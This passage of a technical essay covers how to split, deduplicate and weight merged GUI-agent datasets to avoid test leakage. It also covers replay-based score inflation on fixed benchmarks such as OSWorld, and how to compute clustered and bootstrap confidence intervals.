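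Leakage through derived datasets is harder to see. AITZ adds reasoning to episodes from Android in the Wild and has its own test set, so an episode in that test set may be a training episode in the parent dataset. If the derived version has new file names and a reworded instruction, searching for identical text won't find the match, but searching for the original episode number will, provided that everyone who converted the data kept it.

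### The same sources in many training sets

The same datasets appear in several training collections. Yang and colleagues trained GUI-Libra on GUI-Odyssey, AMEX, AndroidControl, AITZ, Android in the Wild, GUIAct and Multimodal-Mind2Web, largely following the list for an earlier agent, Aguvis. Xu and colleagues used the first five for their world models, reserving GUI-Odyssey for testing. Both collections include AITZ and Android in the Wild, the dataset from which AITZ was derived. Mehrotra and colleagues prepared Android in the Wild, AndroidControl, GUI-Odyssey and GUIAct for both training and testing, and the federated-learning benchmark FedGUI also draws on most of these sources.

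None of these papers reports training on test recordings, and some published dataset sizes suggest that the builders left those recordings out. Yang and colleagues list about 1,000 tasks and 8,000 steps for Multimodal-Mind2Web, which fits its training split (7,775 steps) and not the whole dataset (14,193). Xu and colleagues started with 74,722 AndroidControl transitions. The whole dataset has over 9,000 more steps, enough to account for its test and validation data.

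Merging datasets can still weaken a test split meant to measure performance on unseen apps. AndroidControl's "app-unseen" test split has 631 episodes, all in apps absent from its own training data. An agent that also trains on GUI-Odyssey may already have seen those apps. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) audited its own training data and found that 26% of AndroidControl's test episodes involve an app that also appears in GUI-Odyssey, although the devices and tasks differ. A builder who wants to test agents on unseen apps therefore has to compare the app lists of all the sources.

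### Mind2Web's three test splits

Mind2Web is a good model for dividing a merged dataset, because its three test splits differ in how much they may share with the agent's training data. For the cross-domain split, Deng and colleagues held out all 912 tasks from two of the five top-level domains, Information and Service. For the cross-website split, they held out whole websites from the other three domains (Travel, Shopping and Entertainment), with 177 tasks. The cross-task split is a random 20% of the remaining tasks (252), and the other 1,009 are for training.

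For an agent trained on this data, the cross-task split contains new tasks on websites from the training set. The cross-website split contains new websites, though the training set includes others of the same kind, such as other airlines. The cross-domain split contains websites of kinds that aren't in the training set.

(The task counts add up to 2,350, but the published website counts don't add up to 137. The training and cross-domain websites alone come to 146, though the two groups shouldn't share any.)

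A lower score on unfamiliar websites may mean that the agent had learned the familiar ones by heart, or just that the unfamiliar ones are harder. A model without the same training helps to tell these apart:

| Model | Trained on Mind2Web's training tasks in that paper | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Yes | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 17.4% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
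| GUI-Libra-8B | Yes | 51.2% | 47.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, its base model | No | 44.7% | 41.0% | 45.6% |

The first two rows are from Deng and colleagues' paper, and the other two are from Yang and colleagues' tests on their corrected screenshot version. Let $T$ be the trained model's score and $B$ the comparison model's. The extra benefit of training on familiar websites is then

$$(T_{\text{task}} - B_{\text{task}}) - (T_{\text{domain}} - B_{\text{domain}}).$$

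For Flan-T5-XL this is 34.6 − 21.0 = 13.6 points. GPT-3.5 did no worse on the cross-domain split, so the websites in that split probably aren't much harder, and Flan-T5-XL seems to have learned a good deal about particular sites. GPT-3.5 is only a rough control, though, because it is a different kind of model. For GUI-Libra-8B the result is 6.5 − 6.8 = −0.3 points. Its training helped as much in unfamiliar domains as on familiar websites, which is some evidence against memorisation. The check can't detect anything Qwen3-VL-8B had memorised before this training.

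Phone datasets have similar splits. GUI-Odyssey has one by task, one by app and one by device, and the device split reserves all 1,381 episodes from the Pixel Tablet for testing. AndroidControl's four test splits overlap, as Li and colleagues point out. An episode from an unseen category of apps also counts as unseen-app and unseen-task, so averaging the splits counts some episodes several times.

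### Dividing a merged dataset

A builder can adapt Mind2Web's approach to several sources:

1. Give every recording the identifier of its original episode, and carry it through all derived and converted versions. All steps, rewritten instructions and quiz questions from that episode stay together.
2. Group episodes whose instructions follow the same template. "Find one-way flights from New York to Toronto" and "find one-way flights from Boston to Denver" belong in one group.
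3. For tests on unfamiliar software, also group by app or website, across all sources.
4. Assign whole groups to the training or test side. If any episode in a group is in a test set that one of the sources has already published, keep the whole group out of training.
5. Search for near-duplicate screens that the groups missed.
6. Reserve at least one complete source for testing.

Grouping episodes by app may put most of the phone data into a single group, because GUI-Odyssey's tasks span several apps. If one recording links Gmail to Chrome and another links Chrome to YouTube, a program that follows every link will group all three apps together. It is more practical to choose the test apps first and remove every training episode that uses one of them.

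*FocusMem* describes a check similar to the first two steps. Its agent can look up earlier recordings while it works, so a copy of the test task could leak during the test. The system excludes any recording whose task identifier, annotated instance or instruction template matches that of the test task, both when building the training set and at each lookup.

A common tool for the near-duplicate search is a perceptual hash, which reduces an image to a short string of bits so that similar images get similar strings. *GUI-JEPA* used 64-bit hashes to compare the 9,987 screenshots in AndroidControl's test episodes with 189,262 training screenshots from GUI-Odyssey and VideoCUA, a collection of desktop recordings. Random pairs typically differed in 32 bits. Pairs that differed in eight bits or fewer counted as possible matches, which a pixel comparison then had to confirm.

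| Test screenshots compared with | Share with a match |
|---|---|
| GUI-Odyssey and VideoCUA, hash only | 9.5% |
| GUI-Odyssey and VideoCUA, confirmed | 0.58% |
| 4,000 AndroidControl training episodes, hash only | 35.0% |

The confirmed matches were all generic system screens, and removing the 43 episodes that contained them lowered the agent's score by 0.2 points. Removing all 549 episodes with an unconfirmed match lowered its score from 52.9% on the full test to 51.1%. The drop could be a small effect of familiarity, or episodes with generic screens may be easier.

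The last row shows that a similar screen alone isn't a good reason to delete a test item. A third of AndroidControl's test screenshots resemble one from its training episodes, because every phone has a home screen and a settings menu. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) allows individual screens and actions to recur, and its audit instead looks for the same record, trajectory, target, full model input or sequence of past actions in both the training and test data. For a test of next actions, a sensible rule would be to remove an item if the training data has a near-identical screen with the same instruction template and the same recorded answer.

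Holding out a complete source guards against similarities that no search would find, such as an annotator's habit of opening apps by name. In *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such habits matter in a related setting. They trained agents to use descriptions of earlier routes, some faulty, and tested the agents on three datasets. On one dataset, CUTG, the descriptions raised a small model's accuracy by 11.7 points if it had trained on CUTG, but by only 6.6 or 4.7 points if it had trained on one of the other two.

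A conversion error in the held-out source, such as reversed scroll directions, can also lower the scores of agents trained on other sources, so the builder should rule out such errors before concluding that an agent failed to generalise.

### Replaying a stored solution

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) ran an online test of how far memory alone can take an agent. For each task, they stored the clicks and keystrokes from a successful run by a strong model. A script of about one megabyte then replayed them without any input from the screen.

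| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's success | Blind replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone, 96 of its 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task from the same state every time, so the right button is always in the same place. DigiWorld, which D'Oro and colleagues built themselves, varies the details of the task, the data in the app, the visual theme and the starting screen. Its 15 apps have over 3.2 million verified combinations. The script succeeded on DigiWorld only in simple navigation tasks, such as logging out, where the button doesn't move.

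The script's advantage on fixed benchmarks follows from how it gets its recordings. Suppose the source model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and makes $k$ independent attempts. All of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, and then the script has nothing to replay. Otherwise it stores a successful run. In a deterministic environment the same actions from the same starting state always have the same result, so the replay succeeds too. Over $N$ tasks, the script's expected success rate is therefore

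$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

This is also the definition of pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. With a 50% chance per attempt and four attempts, it is

$$1 - 0.5^4 = 93.75\%.$$

The script would thus solve almost 94% of such tasks, although the model it copies solves half of them on any one attempt.

The gain depends on how the model's successes are spread across tasks. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its success rate is again 50%, but the script also gets 50% however many attempts it draws on. The tiny gap on OSWorld may mean that Claude solved most tasks there either nearly every time or almost never, or that the script drew on few attempts. D'Oro and colleagues don't report how many attempts it used.

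Pass@k has the same weakness in offline tests. On Yang and colleagues' corrected AndroidControl data, GUI-Libra-8B matched 64.3% of steps on the first try, compared with 56.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. With four tries per step, Qwen led by 72.9% to 70.6%. A lookup table of each model's matching answers would reproduce the four-try scores without any model. Those scores also don't reflect ordinary use, because someone who asks an agent to buy a shirt can't choose the best of four purchases.

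The replayed runs all came from AI agents, but published human solutions could be used in the same way. *OSWorld-Human* describes human trajectories for all 369 OSWorld tasks, each with the fewest steps its annotators thought necessary, and the draft says they will be released. They were made to measure efficiency, and the best agents took 1.5 to 2.4 times as many steps as needed. They cover the whole benchmark, whereas an agent's recordings cover only the tasks it solved. A blind script would need exact coordinates and timings, but an agent that can read the screen could follow even a plain list of steps. Anyone who trains on these trajectories should therefore stop reporting OSWorld scores as evidence of general ability.

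Offline tests are even more exposed, since their screens are files that never change. A lookup table linking each test screen and instruction to its recorded answer would score 100%. A builder can't vary stored pages as freely as DigiWorld varies its apps, but can crop a full-page capture at a different height, which moves the target without changing the task. The builder can also change the instruction, for example by asking for a green shirt instead of a blue one on the same page, and have a person mark the new answer. If an agent does much worse on the changed items than on the originals, while other agents do about equally well on both, it has probably memorised some answers.

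### Error bars for steps that belong together

A test without leakage still covers only a sample of tasks, so its score has a margin of error. The usual formula assumes that every step is an independent trial, but steps from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Let $n$ be the number of steps, $m$ the average number per task, and $\rho$ the share of the variation in step results that comes from differences between tasks. The test then gives roughly as much information as

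$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent steps.

In the earlier example of a model that gets 72% of steps right on half of its tasks and 32% on the other half, $\rho$ is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. The cross-task split of Multimodal-Mind2Web has 1,339 steps from 177 tasks, or 7.6 per task, so it would give about as much precision as 650 independent steps. For a score of 52%, the 95% margin of error grows from ±2.7 to ±3.8 points. A lead of two or three points over a published score could then easily be due to chance.

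Several prompts for the same step don't add much information either. Han and colleagues' data files contain 65,078 samples, but these come from 5,006 decision points, each in 13 versions with different hints and output formats. Han and colleagues warn readers not to treat the sample count as the number of different screens or tasks. Their test set has 666 decision points, each presented with six different hints, for a total of 3,996 prompts. At a score near 50%, treating the prompts as independent gives a margin of error of ±1.6 percentage points. If a model mostly gives the same answer whatever the hint, the correct margin is close to ±3.8 points.

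Task success rates need different care, because they are often near zero. The textbook margin of error shrinks to nothing if a model fails every task, as though more tests couldn't change the result. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which doesn't have this fault. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $R$ trials, with $z$ = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2R} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{R}+\dfrac{z^2}{4R^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{R}}.$$

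In the original Mind2Web paper, GPT-4 completed one of 50 cross-task tasks (2.0%). The 95% Wilson interval is 0.4% to 10.5%, which includes the task success rate of every other system compared earlier on that split.

For step scores and for averages over several sources, it is easier to compute error bars by resampling, known as the bootstrap:

1. Within each source, draw tasks at random with replacement, as many as the source has. A task may appear several times or not at all.
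2. Keep all the steps and prompt versions of each drawn task together. If many tasks share a template or website, draw those groups instead.
3. Calculate each source's score, then the overall average.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

To compare two agents, the builder should use the same drawn tasks for both and record the difference in their scores for each draw. This removes most of the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

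The reliability of a confidence interval depends heavily on which units the builder resamples. In a simulation based on DigiWorld, D'Oro and colleagues checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true score. Resampling only the repeated runs of each task gave 17%. Resampling the app configurations as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks too brought it to 95%.

The split between training and test data also adds some randomness to the results. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison on three more splits with four models each. Their method did better in all 12 cases, and in ten of them the whole confidence interval for the difference was above zero.

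The procedure above keeps the list of sources fixed, just as D'Oro and colleagues keep DigiWorld's list of apps fixed. Its error bars therefore apply to new tasks from the same sources. To estimate how an agent would do on a new source, the builder could also draw the sources at random in each round. With only four or five sources, that estimate is very rough, so publishing the score on each source is more informative.

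### Weighting the sources

Let $\bar s_d$ be an agent's score on source $d$ and $w_d$ that source's weight, with weights that add up to 1. The overall score is

$$\sum_d w_d\,\bar s_d.$$

Pooling all steps gives each source a weight equal to its share of the steps. A per-source average gives them all the same weight. In this invented example, the two methods pick different winners:

| Source | Steps | Agent A | Agent B |
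|---|---|---|---|
| Large phone dataset | 8,000 | 70% | 66% |
| Small web dataset | 1,000 | 40% | 55% |
| Small desktop dataset | 1,000 | 40% | 50% |
| **Pooled average** | 10,000 | 64.0% | 63.3% |
| **Per-source average** | | 50.0% | 57.0% |

Agent A wins the pooled comparison only because it is four points better on phones, where 80% of the steps are.

Real datasets can be even more lopsided. In Android in the Wild, the 306 instructions in the Google-app part account for 4.9 million of the dataset's 5.7 million screens.

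Equal weights have a drawback too, because they give a small source as much influence as a large one. If the desktop dataset had 100 steps instead of 1,000, and clustering halved the information in them, chance variation in that source alone could move the per-source average by nearly five points either way. A builder can avoid this by setting a minimum number of tasks per source or reporting very small sources separately.

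If the benchmark is meant to predict performance for a particular group of users, the weights should reflect what those users do. For a general comparison of agents, equal weights are easier to defend than weights that depend on how many recordings each laboratory could afford. The builder should fix the weights before testing any agent, because with scores like those in the table, anyone could pick the winner afterwards by changing the weights.
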